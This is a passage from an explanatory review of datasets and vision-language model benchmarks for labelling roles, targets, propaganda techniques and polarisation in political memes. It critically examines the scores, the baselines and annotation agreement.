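| Never seen at all in training | 16 | 76 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Among the other systems, the one that scored best on familiar entities used only the picture. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.76 on those entities to 0.48 on entities it had not seen as targets, and to 0.40 on wholly new ones, where always answering "no" would score 0.45. This is probably because it had learned which faces memes tend to attack. DISARM held up better, scoring 0.64 on new entities, but it still found only about 11 of the 16 attacked entities and wrongly flagged nearly 20 others. These figures are very imprecise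 because there were so few cases.

VECTOR, a later system for assigning the four HVVMemes roles, likewise adds background about each entity to the image and text. Its designers reported a 4% improvement over the best system they compared it with.

### Roles without training examples

CheckThat! 2024, a group of shared tasks at the CLEF conference, included another competition on identifying heroes, villains and victims. Its data extended the earlier dataset, balancing the roles better and adding memes that mix English and Hindi.

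Sharma and Chakraborty used this material in 2025 to test models zero-shot. They compared text classifiers, including some designed to detect sentiment or abuse, with instruction-following language models and VLMs. Zero-shot testing removes one problem with the 2022 results, because a model cannot learn from the dataset's training memes that a particular politician is usually the villain, although it may still have learned this from the web.

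Two of the larger models, DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5-VL, did notably better than the rest. DeBERTa-v3 processes only text, so a text-only model was still competitive three years after the shared task. All the models had trouble with victims and with mixed-language memes. Prompts that combined structured instructions with definitions of the roles helped consistently but only slightly, which makes it less likely that the models failed simply because they lacked a definition of "victim". The 2022 annotators also had the definitions, and they agreed least on victims before consolidation.

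### Nine models on IRON-Meme

Bollici and colleagues ran the most informative recent test, on the 1,110 memes of IRON-Meme. They tested nine VLMs zero-shot, in the same three steps as the annotators: the social identities in the meme, then a viewpoint for each identity, then one or more roles for each.

The table shows macro-F1 for each step. The random baseline assigns each label with a probability equal to its share in the gold labels.

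| Model | Identities | Viewpoints | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 51.99 | 93.20 | 64.14 |
| Kimi-K3 | 52.78 | 92.61 | 57.88 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 38.60 | 79.61 | 46.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 43.42 | 77.93 | 45.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 36.35 | 77.05 | 41.74 |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.58 | 77.98 | 40.60 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 13.07 | 77.10 | 34.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.41 | 72.78 | 23.52 |
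| Molmo-7B | 5.80 | 71.08 | 11.70 |
| Random baseline | 11.45 | 64.94 | 21.09 |

Kimi-K3 and Gemini-3.6-Flash are far ahead of the other seven models. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the other seven have between 7 and 27.5 billion. Google doesn't publish the size of Gemini-3.6-Flash. Size is an obvious explanation for the gap, but Bollici and colleagues note that they did not control for other differences, such as training data. Gemini-3.6-Flash is one of Google's high-efficiency models rather than its largest, so its score of 64.14 is probably not the limit of what current models can do.

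The clearest evidence about reasoning comes from two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that are the same size. The "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, scored 7 points higher than the other on identities, nearly 4 points higher on roles and less than a point higher on viewpoints.

Some of the low scores have little to do with how well a model understands memes. Molmo-7B did worse than random guessing on identities and roles, partly because it often failed to follow the required format. The scoring software couldn't read 52.7% of its answers about identities. The software also rejected "Woman" where the permitted label was "Women", because it handled plurals only by ignoring a final "s". These failures matter to a researcher who needs usable output, but they shouldn't count as evidence that a small model can't tell whom a meme mocks.

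Gemini and Kimi mostly err by assigning extra roles. Gemini found about 76% of the gold roles, but only 60% of the roles it assigned were in the gold labels. Kimi found 81% of the gold roles, and 48% of the roles it assigned were in the gold labels. Some of the extra roles may be defensible, because the gold labels leave out any role that only one of the three annotators chose.

Gemini's 64.14 and the 58.67 that won the 2022 competition come from different tests, so the gap of five or six points doesn't measure four years of progress. The IRON-Meme test is harder because it has nine roles instead of four, covers groups instead of named entities, and allows no training on the dataset, but easier because the researchers gave the models a great deal of help.

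### How much the supplied answers help

At each step after the first, Bollici and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with the gold labels. This lets them measure each skill separately, since a model that names the wrong group at the first step can still get credit for roles at the third. But the score of 64.14 therefore measures only how well the model chooses roles when it is given the right groups and told which of them the meme favours.

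If a meme mocks Democrats, the prompt in the role test already states that the meme is about Democrats and that they are the outgroup. The model doesn't have to recognise a donkey as the party's symbol or work out whether the praise in the caption is sarcastic. An outgroup is usually a villain, fool, monster or loser, so in most cases the model only has to choose among four roles instead of nine. The prompt also states that victims usually belong to the ingroup.

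A smaller test on 214 of the memes gives a rough idea of how much this help raises scores. Gemini had to do all three steps using its own answers. Its macro-F1 was 50.99 for roles, about 13 points lower than in the main test, and 78.87 for viewpoints, about 14 points lower.

Some of that drop has causes other than the missing help. Models get no help with the identity step in either test, yet Gemini's macro-F1 on it also fell, from 51.99 to 46.15. The 214 memes may be somewhat harder, or a few rare labels may have lowered the average. Micro-F1 is less sensitive to rare labels because it pools all the labels instead of giving each class equal weight. By that measure, Gemini's score fell by about 2 points on identities and 11 on roles, so most of the drop in the role score probably comes from losing the gold identities and viewpoints.

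The unaided score is the relevant one for running a model on new memes, because nobody will have labelled the groups in advance. The 2022 results call for the same caution, since the organisers supplied the entities.

### Which roles and groups models confuse

Most of Gemini's role errors on the 214 memes confuse one unfavourable role with another or one favourable role with another. Far fewer mistake praise for an attack. Bollici and colleagues found that Gemini tends to give different unfavourable roles the same label. They identify that label as "villain" in the main text of their paper but as "fool" in the appendix, where they include true villains among the cases that Gemini mislabels as fools.

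A researcher who counts how often memes portray a party unfavourably could tolerate a model that confuses villains with fools, but one who wants to know whether memes increasingly portray opponents as evil, and not merely as stupid, could not. The model will overcount vilification if it labels every insult "villain" and undercount it if it labels villains "fools".

The most serious confusion is between "victim" and the unfavourable roles. The appendix groups them together because models mix them up, although a victim in the IRON-Meme scheme is innocent and deserves sympathy. Victims and losers both fare badly in a meme, but the meme invites pity for victims and contempt for losers, so a model that confuses the two has misunderstood the author's attitude.

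Gemini also swaps roles between opponents. In one IRON-Meme example, all three annotators labelled men as victims and women as villains. A model that swapped the two would identify the right groups and roles but wrongly describe the meme as an attack on men.

Models make a related mistake when they name the groups. Across all nine models, the most frequent substitutions include "misogynist/male supremacist" where the gold label is "women" (190 cases) and "climate change skeptic/denier" where it is "climate activist" (82 cases). A model that answers "misogynist/male supremacist" instead of "women" may be describing the person who would post such a meme rather than the people it portrays. That would show some understanding of the meme, but the answer is still wrong, and a count based on such answers would report attacks on misogynists where there were attacks on women.

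Rarer roles generally have lower scores. Across all nine models pooled, F1 is 62.4 for "villain", which has 362 gold labels, and 27.2 for "hero", which has 46. These figures include the weakest models, so they understate what Gemini can do. The models were tested zero-shot and never saw the dataset's labels, so rarity alone can't explain the results as it could for a trained system. Heroes may also be harder to identify because political memes often praise someone only by contrast with an opponent, and because the favourable roles overlap. For example, a scientist who corrects a politician could reasonably be a hero, a sage or a winner.

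"Loser" is a clearer exception to the pattern, with an F1 of only 33.8 despite 257 gold labels. The wording of the prompt may partly explain the low score. The annotation framework defines losers as lacking success, status or fulfilling relationships, but the prompt describes them as "defeated, powerless, unsuccessful, marginalized", and a marginalised group could just as well be a victim. The prompt also lists "threatening" under both "villain" and "monster". Retesting with the annotators' full definitions and worked examples would show how many of these errors come from the instructions.

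### Do descriptions of templates help?

Gemini identified roles less accurately when Bollici and colleagues added a description of each meme's template, taken from the website Know Your Meme, to the prompt. Its macro-F1 for roles fell from 65.2 to 61.9. Precision dropped by 4.9 points and recall by 1.6, so the descriptions mainly led the model to add wrong roles.

In two examples, Gemini gave the wrong label after reading a description of the meme's template. In the first meme, Batman slaps Robin over a confusion between two ocean currents. The gold label for the climate activist is "sage", which Gemini chose when it had no description. After reading that the template shows Batman slapping his protégé, it answered "fool" and "loser". The second meme demeans women, and the annotators labelled them "loser". Gemini labelled them "sage" after reading that the template features a woman who gives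 sexual advice.

The researchers offer two explanations. Meme makers often reuse a template in a new or ironic way, so its usual meaning can mislead. Also, Know Your Meme entries mostly cover where a template came from and what it refers to, with less on how people use it. The Batman description supports the second explanation, because it gives the comic's publication date but omits the usual joke, in which one character abruptly corrects or silences another.

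A third possibility is that Gemini had already learned the templates from its training data, so a description would add little except distraction. The nine models did no better on templates that are frequent in IRON-Meme than on rare ones, but that doesn't rule this out, because a template that is rare in the dataset may still be common on the web.

These descriptions did not help Gemini in this experiment. Its score fell by 3.3 points, about three times the difference between its two scores without descriptions (65.2 here and 64.14 in the main test), so the drop is probably more than random variation. A smaller model whose training data did not include a template might benefit from a description, especially a short note on how people use the template.

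### The model against untrained people

On the same 214 memes, Bollici and colleagues compared Gemini with five people who had not had the annotators' training. Neither the model nor the people saw any gold labels. Averaged over the three steps, Gemini's macro-F1 was 58.67 and the people's was 49.38. (That the winning score in the 2022 competition was also 58.67 is a coincidence. It came from a different system, dataset and task.)

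| Step | Gemini-3.6-Flash, macro-F1 | Untrained people, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | 46.15 | 35.86 |
| Viewpoints | 78.87 | 75.30 |
| Roles | 50.99 | 36.97 |
| Average | 58.67 | 49.38 |

The gap between Gemini and the people is small for viewpoints and large for roles. The difference in roles is mostly because the people more often left a role unassigned. With all roles pooled, Gemini found 72% of the gold labels and the people found 50%. The roles that each did assign matched the gold labels about equally often, 46% of the time for Gemini and 45% for the people.

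A research team that needs thousands of memes labelled under this scheme would still get labels closer to the trained annotators' from Gemini than from untrained workers. Gemini would probably also cost much less.

This result doesn't show that Gemini understands political memes better than people do. The gold labels come from students who had worked with a detailed codebook for three months. An untrained person might understand a joke but call its target a fool where someone following the codebook would choose "loser". The scoring treats this the same as a complete misreading. Bollici and colleagues suggest that people are limited by their biases and that the model has broader background knowledge. Both may be true, but the experiment can't separate their effects from the effect of being unfamiliar with the labels.

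A comparison with trained people would be more revealing. The three annotators' own answers provide a rough one. The Jaccard index, J, can be converted into an F1 score for a pair of annotators:

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

The annotators' index of 0.532 for roles alone corresponds to an F1 of about 69, and their index of 0.403 for the full combination of identity, viewpoint and role corresponds to about 57. Gemini's unaided micro-F1 for roles, which gives credit only when the identity is also right, was 56. This would place the model near a trained annotator or somewhat below one. The estimate is crude because it converts averages and compares the model's match with a consensus to one annotator's match with another. Scoring each annotator, and the model, against labels that the other two annotators agreed on would give a better comparison.

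### Pointing to the target

A model can assign the right role for a bad reason, such as recognising a politician whom memes usually attack. One way to check is to ask the model which part of the meme its answer is based on. *HarmTrace*, from August 2026, applies this check to the targets of harmful memes. The model must decide whether a meme is harmful and, if it is, name the category of target and the specific target, copy the words that refer to the target, and draw a box around it in the picture.

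The main measure, joint record accuracy, is the share of harmful memes for which the model gets every part of the answer right. The category must match the gold answer exactly, but the name and the copied words may differ slightly. The area shared by the model's box and the annotators' box must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. If the meme doesn't mention or show the target, the model must leave that part blank.

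| Model | Harmful or not, accuracy (%) | Whole record correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.88 | 47.95 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 73.38 | 44.75 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.27 | 38.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.92 | 28.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.75 | 17.58 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.97 | 6.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after HarmTrace training | 80.15 | 52.51 |

The six models without special training differ by only about 6 points in the first column but by more than 40 in the second. They would therefore look nearly equal on a test that covered only whether a meme is harmful. Such a test is also fairly weak, because answering "not harmful" every time would be right for 59% of the test memes.

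The second column is strict, and a low score there doesn't always mean that the model misjudged the target. GPT-5.2 named the right category for 63% of the harmful memes, but its box met the overlap requirement for only 39%. Drawing an accurate box is a separate skill from understanding a meme, and this may partly explain why *Large Scale Narrative Analysis of Multimodal Memes* (2026), which groups memes by target and by the opinion they express, rates the best models as highly accurate at identifying targets.

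In the first of HarmTrace's two training stages, the researchers trained the model on 6,005 worked answers that Gemini 3 Flash had written and that matched the gold labels, giving extra weight to the words that name the target. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's share of fully correct records from 17.58% to 45.89%. Without the extra weight, the share was 43.15%, so most of the improvement came from the examples themselves.

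The second stage of HarmTrace's training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers for each meme, and training makes the better ones more likely. The harmfulness label and the description of the target are scored separately, and the target is scored only when the model has correctly recognised a harmful meme. Each answer's reward then depends on how far its score is above or below the average of the eight, relative to the spread of the scores.

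That method works poorly when all the answers are poor. Suppose four answers get target scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The average is 0.25, so the last answer gets a strong positive signal of about 1.7, although it is mostly wrong. HarmTrace adds an imaginary perfect answer with a score of 1 to the calculation. The average becomes 0.4, and the last answer's signal falls to zero. With this change and the separate scoring, the result was 52.51%, compared with 49.09% for a standard form of reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.23 to 6.85 points, so the advantage could be very small.

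The annotators who made the gold labels started from drafts by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers also tested these three models, so the labels could favour them. To check, annotators labelled 200 memes without seeing any drafts, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. GPT-5.2 also scored low despite supplying drafts, which suggests that supplying them gave no great advantage.

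Even the trained model can misidentify a meme's target. One test meme mentions a man in its text and uses "dishwasher" as an insult for the woman in the picture. The model named the man as the target. To answer correctly, it had to connect the insult in the text to the woman shown only in the picture.

These results apply only indirectly to political memes, because the dataset has no target category for politicians or parties and, under its guidelines, general criticism is harmless. Many attacks on politicians would therefore not count as harmful. No one appears to have run the same test on heroes, villains and victims. A model would then have to identify the words or images that cast a senator as the villain, not just the senator.

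## How is propaganda in memes labelled, and can models find it?

Memes can be labelled for how they portray someone (a role label) or for the rhetorical means they use (a technique label). *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) describes a meme that shows the difference. It presents an exchange involving Ilhan Omar, a Democratic member of the US Congress, and its message is that hating Donald Trump is something terrorists do.

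Under the HVVMemes scheme, Omar would be labelled a villain. Trump would probably be labelled "other", because the meme takes his side without praising him or showing that anyone wronged him.

Annotators labelled four propaganda techniques in this meme. Two come from the text alone: loaded language, for the word "HATE", and name-calling, for the word "TERRORIST". The other two, smears and reductio ad Hitlerum, depend on the picture, which makes clear that Omar is the target. Reductio ad Hitlerum means discrediting an idea by linking it to people the audience despises.

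Neither set of labels can replace the other. Omar would still be labelled a villain if the meme had called her corrupt, so her role label doesn't show how the meme attacks her. The four technique labels apply to the meme as a whole, so readers can't tell from them that it attacks Omar rather than Trump.

### Twenty-two techniques

SemEval is a long-running series of shared tasks on language technology. For the 2021 task, Dimitrov and colleagues collected 950 English memes from 26 public Facebook groups, 23 of them about US and Canadian politics. Like the builders of HarMeme, they left out cartoons. They compiled a list of 22 propaganda techniques from older inventories. Twenty can appear in words or pictures, and the other two, transfer and appeal to strong emotions, apply only to pictures.

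The table gives six of the techniques, with examples from the task's guidelines.

| Technique | What it does | Example | Memes, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smears | Damages someone's reputation | A picture and caption that together make Joe Biden look unpopular | 602 |
| Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional force | "killed thousands of innocents" | 492 |
| Name-calling | Gives the target a label the audience hates, fears or admires | "the most corrupt President ever" | 347 |
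| Glittering generalities | Links someone to things the audience values | A flattering picture of Trump beside good economic figures | 112 |
| Transfer | Carries the associations of one thing over to another | A hammer and sickle over pictures of two politicians | 95 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Wins support by alarming people about the alternative | A warning that gun control ends well only for those who control the guns | 91 |

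The techniques overlap in the guidelines, where "the most corrupt President ever" is both name-calling and exaggeration, and "warmonger" is both name-calling and loaded language. Smears is the most common technique, but it adds the least information to a role label, because a meme that smears someone nearly always casts that person as a villain. Its definition is also partly circular, because it defines a smear as an effort to damage a reputation "by propounding negative propaganda".

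Three annotators first labelled each meme's text, and the whole team of six discussed the answers until they agreed. Annotators then looked at the complete meme alongside the agreed text labels, and the team discussed the labels again. The total number of labels rose from 1,642 for the text to 2,488 for the complete memes, and smear labels rose from 263 to 602. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that many techniques can't be found without the picture. This is probably right, but the procedure also made an increase more likely, because annotators in the second round already had the text labels and were asked to look for what was missing.

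Agreement between each annotator and the final labels averaged 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle several labels per meme, and ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. The annotators took part in the discussions that produced the final labels, so these figures overstate how much people agree when they label memes independently.

Fifteen teams entered the contest on complete memes. The official measure was micro-F1, which pools all the labels:

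micro-F1 = 2 × correct labels / (labels predicted + gold labels)

A program that labels every meme "smears" is correct for 602 of the 950 memes in the dataset. Its micro-F1 is 2 × 602 / (950 + 2,488) = 0.35 on the whole dataset and 0.354 on the test memes. The winning team, Alpha, reached a micro-F1 of 0.581 with an ensemble of networks that process text and images. Alpha's macro-F1 was only 0.273, which means it did badly on most of the rarer techniques.

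The ranking depended heavily on the measure. The team LT3-UGent came fourteenth with a micro-F1 of 0.332, below the program that always answers "smears", but its macro-F1 of 0.264 was the second best. Macro-F1 is unstable here because some techniques are rare. Only five of the 950 memes use bandwagon, the claim that everyone else is already doing something.

### Partial credit and newer models

The task's multilingual successor, SemEval-2024 Task 4, arranged the 22 techniques in a hierarchy. *UkrMeme* (Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova, 2026) uses the same hierarchy and explains its scoring. The techniques belong to broader categories such as pathos (appeals to emotion), logos (appeals to reasoning) and ad hominem (attacks on a person). Before calculating precision and recall, the scoring software adds these categories to both the gold labels and the model's answers.

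Suppose the gold label is "name-calling" and a model answers "smears". Ordinary F1 is 0. In a simplified hierarchy where both techniques come directly under ad hominem, the gold labels become "name-calling, ad hominem" and the model's answers become "smears, ad hominem". One of the two labels matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. This treats near misses sensibly, but it raises scores, so hierarchical F1 scores from 2024 or later are not comparable with the plain F1 scores of 2021.

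Andrushko and colleagues tested four VLMs zero-shot on two sets of memes. For the first, they took the 200 test memes from 2021, had GPT-5 translate the text into Ukrainian, put the translation back into the picture and kept the 158 that came out well. The second set contains 200 Ukrainian memes about the war with Russia, collected in early 2026. The table shows hierarchical micro-F1 for models given both the picture and the extracted text. The random baseline assigns each technique as often as it occurs in the data.

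| Model | Translated 2021 memes | Ukrainian war memes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.613 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.569 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.537 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.523 | 0.342 |
| Random baseline | 0.376 | 0.256 |

All four models did much worse on the Ukrainian memes. GPT-4.1-mini scored almost the same on the translations as on the English originals of the first set (0.603), so language can't be the main reason for its lower score. The Ukrainian memes require more local knowledge. One presents a monument to Lenin "founding Ukraine" and lists its materials as bronze, granite and Alzheimer's. The joke probably refers to Vladimir Putin's claim that Lenin created Ukraine, and a model that doesn't know the claim would struggle to see who the meme mocks.

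Many of the Ukrainian memes also use none of the techniques, but the models often found some anyway. Where the annotators had chosen "no propaganda", Qwen3-VL-4B answered "loaded language" 36 times, "slogans" 31 times and "exaggeration" 29 times. A meme about missiles is emotionally charged even without a rhetorical trick, and the model seems to treat the subject as evidence of one. The Qwen models made the opposite error when they had only the text of the translated memes, answering "no propaganda" for 31 memes although only two of the 158 lack a technique.

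People also had trouble with the finer distinctions. Two native speakers who labelled the Ukrainian memes independently largely agreed on whether a meme used any propaganda technique (kappa was 0.78 for "no propaganda") but often disagreed about which one (0.51 for smears, 0.34 for name-calling and 0.15 for loaded language). Andrushko and colleagues attribute the lowest figure to how rarely loaded language occurs in the set, which can lower kappa even when annotators seldom disagree.

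These results are a poor guide to the limits of current AI, because three of the models are small and the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini, is a smaller version of a 2025 model. On IRON-Meme, much larger or newer models did far better than small ones, and the same may well be true here.

Andrushko and colleagues also stress that they see the Ukrainian memes mainly as humour that ordinary people use to cope and keep up morale, not as state propaganda. The technique labels fit such memes as well as they fit those from an organised campaign, so a count of techniques measures the use of a rhetorical style rather than the amount of propaganda in circulation.

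### Propaganda or not?

ArMeme is a dataset of 5,725 Arabic memes from social media. Each meme has one of four labels: 3,764 are "not propaganda", 1,388 are "propaganda", 286 are "not a meme" and 287 are "other". A later version adds written explanations. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared many systems on the dataset's 1,134 test memes.

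| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not propaganda" | 0.658 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-101, trained on pictures only | 0.658 | 0.198 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on text only | 0.715 | 0.509 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, trained to classify | 0.766 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, trained to reason and explain | 0.728 | 0.612 |

The first row is calculated from the label counts. ResNet-101 matches it to three decimal places, so it had almost certainly learned to give the most common answer every time. The text carries much more of the information than the image, and a fairly small text-only network beat GPT-4.1. But the network learned from thousands of labelled examples, which showed how the annotators separated "propaganda" from "other", while GPT-4.1 had only instructions.

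The macro-F1 of 0.612 is higher than any earlier result on ArMeme, but the model recognised only 41.8% of the propaganda memes, or about 115 of 275. Half of the macro-F1 comes from the classes "not a meme" and "other", which together cover only 113 test examples and matter little to someone studying propaganda.

Those small classes also make improvements look larger than they are. The last stage of training raised macro-F1 from 0.597 to 0.612. Judging from the recall figures, the model correctly labelled about five more propaganda memes, two more non-memes and one more "other", but about six fewer memes that were not propaganda. The net gain was two correct answers out of 1,134.

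ArMeme had no technique labels, so Kmainasi and colleagues used AI models to write them. GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Scout each chose from 23 techniques, and Gemini-3-Pro merged their answers. On about 150 memes, the merged labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (0.77 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance). Adding the technique labels to the first stage of training raised macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.51. After a further stage, the versions trained with and without the labels were only about two points apart, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which scored higher. The labels may therefore be useful for training, but they would make a weak test of technique detection, because a model could score well by labelling memes the way the three models do.

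### Who decides that a meme is persuasive?

A meme can use several propaganda techniques without persuading anyone. Kumari, Shinde and Ekbal (2023) tried to label persuasion more directly in *The Persuasive Memescape*. They used 126 search terms, many about Indian politics and religion, to find 6,000 memes that mix Hindi and English. Annotators decided whether each meme was persuasive, what kind of influence it had, and which of nine devices it used. Most of the devices are figures of speech, such as metaphor, irony, alliteration and puns, so they have little in common with the SemEval techniques.

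Three people aged 20 to 25 labelled the memes. All had undergraduate degrees, experience in language technology and knowledge of Indian affairs. They were told to call a meme persuasive if it was meant to influence attitudes, behaviour or beliefs, so they had to judge its maker's intentions. They labelled 3,535 of the 6,000 memes persuasive.

Annotators scored the effect of each persuasive meme from −2 to 2. Kumari and colleagues state that they measured perceived persuasiveness because actual persuasion is hard to measure directly. They did not show the memes to an audience or record anyone's opinions before and after. The scale also combines the strength of an influence with its moral value, so −2 means the annotators saw a strong, harmful influence and 2 means they saw a strong, beneficial one. A meme that many people found convincing could get either score, depending on whether the annotators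 approved of its message.

The annotators gave only 174 of the 2,818 persuasive memes in the training set a positive score for their effect, while 1,666 scored negative and 978 neutral. After discussion, their agreement was high, at 0.72 for whether a meme is persuasive and 0.89 for its effect. But the three annotators were similar in age and education, so their ratings may not predict how a rural voter or an older party member would react.

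The best macro-F1 scores, all from systems that predate current VLMs, were 0.73 for identifying whether a meme is persuasive, 0.46 for identifying its effect and 0.35 for identifying its devices. The first score may partly reflect topic, since a system could do fairly well by separating politics from everyday life. The most distinctive words in the persuasive memes include "Pappu", a mocking nickname for the politician Rahul Gandhi, and "Chaukidar" (watchman), a title that Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave himself, while those in the other memes include "school", "mobile" and "party".

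### Ideology and polarisation in Arabic memes

*ArPoMeme*, published in May 2026, has about 7,300 Arabic memes with two kinds of label. One is ideology, which the researchers took from the Facebook pages that posted the memes. Every meme from a page that calls itself "Nationalist memes", for example, counts as pan-Arabist. Satirical pages supplied 3,731 memes, leftist pages 2,608, Islamist pages 788 and pan-Arabist pages 235.

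This method avoids asking annotators to guess a meme-maker's politics, and it lets communities describe themselves. But the label describes the page rather than each meme, and annotators found that 11% of the memes from pan-Arabist pages weren't political at all. A model trained to predict ideology could also learn to recognise a page's logo or usual font. The choice of pages is biased too, because the researchers found them partly through Facebook's rankings, which favour pages that get many reactions.

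The other labels describe polarisation, and people assigned them by looking at each meme. There are three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the meme divide people into opposing camps (us-versus-them framing)?
- Does it insult, humiliate or dehumanise a group (hostility)?
- Does it urge people to act against a group, for instance by boycotting it (a call to action)?

When in doubt, annotators had to answer "no", so the labels probably understate all three.

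Three annotators labelled the same 100 memes to check how well they agreed. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.52 for us-versus-them framing, 0.51 for hostility and 0.39 for calls to action. It was only 0.27 for whether a meme is political, although all three annotators gave the same answer for 95% of the memes. Nearly every meme in the sample is political, so annotators would agree almost every time even by chance, which lowers kappa. Calls to action are rare, which may have lowered their kappa in the same way.

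The researchers report us-versus-them framing in 66% of Islamist memes, 57% of satirical ones and about 45% of leftist and pan-Arabist ones. Hostility appears in 39% of Islamist, 33% of pan-Arabist, 29% of satirical and 24% of leftist memes. Calls to action appear in only 3–5% of each group's memes. If these percentages come from the 549 hand-labelled memes used to test models, the smaller differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

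### What "yes" to everything scores

*ArPoMeme* reports zero-shot tests of three VLMs on the hand-labelled memes. The F1 scores are for "yes" answers only, which makes them easy to misread. A model that answers "yes" to every meme finds all the positive cases, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of memes for which "yes" is correct. Putting these into the F1 formula gives:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

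The annotators labelled 34.3% of the test memes hostile, so a model that calls every meme hostile gets an F1 score of 2 × 0.343 / 1.343 = 0.511. LLaMA-3.2-VL has exactly this score for hostility, and its recall of 1.000 and accuracy of 0.343 confirm that it called every meme hostile.

The other models' results look different against this floor. The shares below follow from each model's accuracy, precision and recall.

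| Question and model | Share of "yes" memes | F1 for always "yes" | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility, LLaMA-3.2-VL | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Hostility, AIN | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Hostility, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Us versus them, AIN | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Us versus them, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The shares for Qwen3-VL-8B differ from those for the other two models, so the researchers probably scored it on different memes or a different version of the labels. Its F1 of 0.766 for us-versus-them framing is the best result in the test, but always answering "yes" would have scored about 0.773. The model was still more accurate than always answering "yes" (0.703 against 0.63), and 76% of the memes it flagged did have the framing. F1 doesn't reflect this advantage because it doesn't count correct "no" answers.

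Accuracy misleads in the opposite direction when positive cases are rare, as with AIN's 91.6% on calls to action. Its 8.4% error rate consists of roughly 19 missed calls to action (3.4 points) and about 27 false alarms (5 points). AIN caught none of the calls to action and was wrong every time it answered "yes", so its F1 is zero. LLaMA-3.2-VL also answered "yes" to everything here, with an accuracy of 3.4% and an F1 of 0.066.

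The explanations that Qwen3-VL-8B gave for its wrong answers suggest that it tended to miss us-versus-them framing when a meme conveyed it through symbols or shared references instead of stating it. It also often labelled memes as hostile because it mistook criticism or satire for an attack on a group. A researcher who used these models to count hostile memes would therefore get inflated figures. The scores imply that AIN flagged about 51% of the memes as hostile, where the annotators found 34%, and that Qwen3-VL-8B flagged about 52%, where they found 39%. These overcounts, of about 17 and 13 points, are roughly as large as the 15-point gap in hostility between Islamist and leftist memes.

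## How are models trained to explain their labels?

Researchers first trained models to explain meme labels by having them imitate written explanations. Some now also score the models' own answers and reward the better ones. The simplest way of adding explanations to training has tended to make the models' labels less accurate. More complex methods usually beat training on labels alone, but they also add finer labels, more training or extra practice on hard cases, so the improvement may not come from the explanations.

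Only the oldest system described here, LUMEN, explains why a meme portrays someone as a hero, villain or victim. The later systems explain why a meme counts as hateful or as propaganda.

### LUMEN and its three losses

Sharma and colleagues built LUMEN for ExHVV, the dataset of human-written explanations in *What do you MEME?*. The system processes each meme in five steps:

1. Character-recognition software extracts the text.
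2. One network writes a caption for the picture, and another turns the picture into 768 numbers.
3. The language model DeBERTa turns the meme's text and the entity's name into 1,536 numbers.
4. T5, a language model that converts one text into another, receives the prompt "Generate explanation for ENTITY as ROLE", followed by the meme's text and the caption. For "leftists" as "victims", it might write that leftists are portrayed as being targeted.
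5. The system combines the numbers for the picture, the numbers from DeBERTa and a further 1,024 numbers from T5, and predicts the role from them.

T5 never receives the picture itself. If the caption describes a politician only as "a man in a suit", T5 can identify him only from the text and the entity's name.

During training, software adjusts the networks to reduce a number called the loss. LUMEN has three losses, each based on −ln(p), where p is the probability that the system assigns to the right answer. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls.

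| Loss | Weight | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Role from text | 0.2 | DeBERTa gives the gold role a high probability, using only the meme's text and the entity's name |
| Explanation | 0.5 | T5 gives a high probability to each successive word of the reference explanation |
| Role from all features | 0.3 | The combined features give the gold role a high probability |

Suppose DeBERTa gives the gold role a probability of 0.5, T5 gives the next word of the reference 0.25, and the combined features give the gold role 0.8. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their weighted sum is 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.90. More than three quarters of this sum comes from the explanation loss, so training would mostly push T5 towards the reference wording. The explanation loss does not reward a correct explanation in different words.

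LUMEN's main limitation is that the prompt already contains the role. In the task Sharma and colleagues define, the system receives a meme, an entity and the entity's role, and has to explain the role. LUMEN therefore can't identify the villain in a new meme. If a user entered the wrong role, T5 would presumably explain that role too.

The same problem affects the role predictor, because it uses numbers that T5 computes from a prompt containing the role. Sharma and colleagues report validation accuracies of up to 98% for role prediction. If the prompts also contained the gold role during validation, as the design implies, this result is almost no evidence of how well LUMEN recognises roles.

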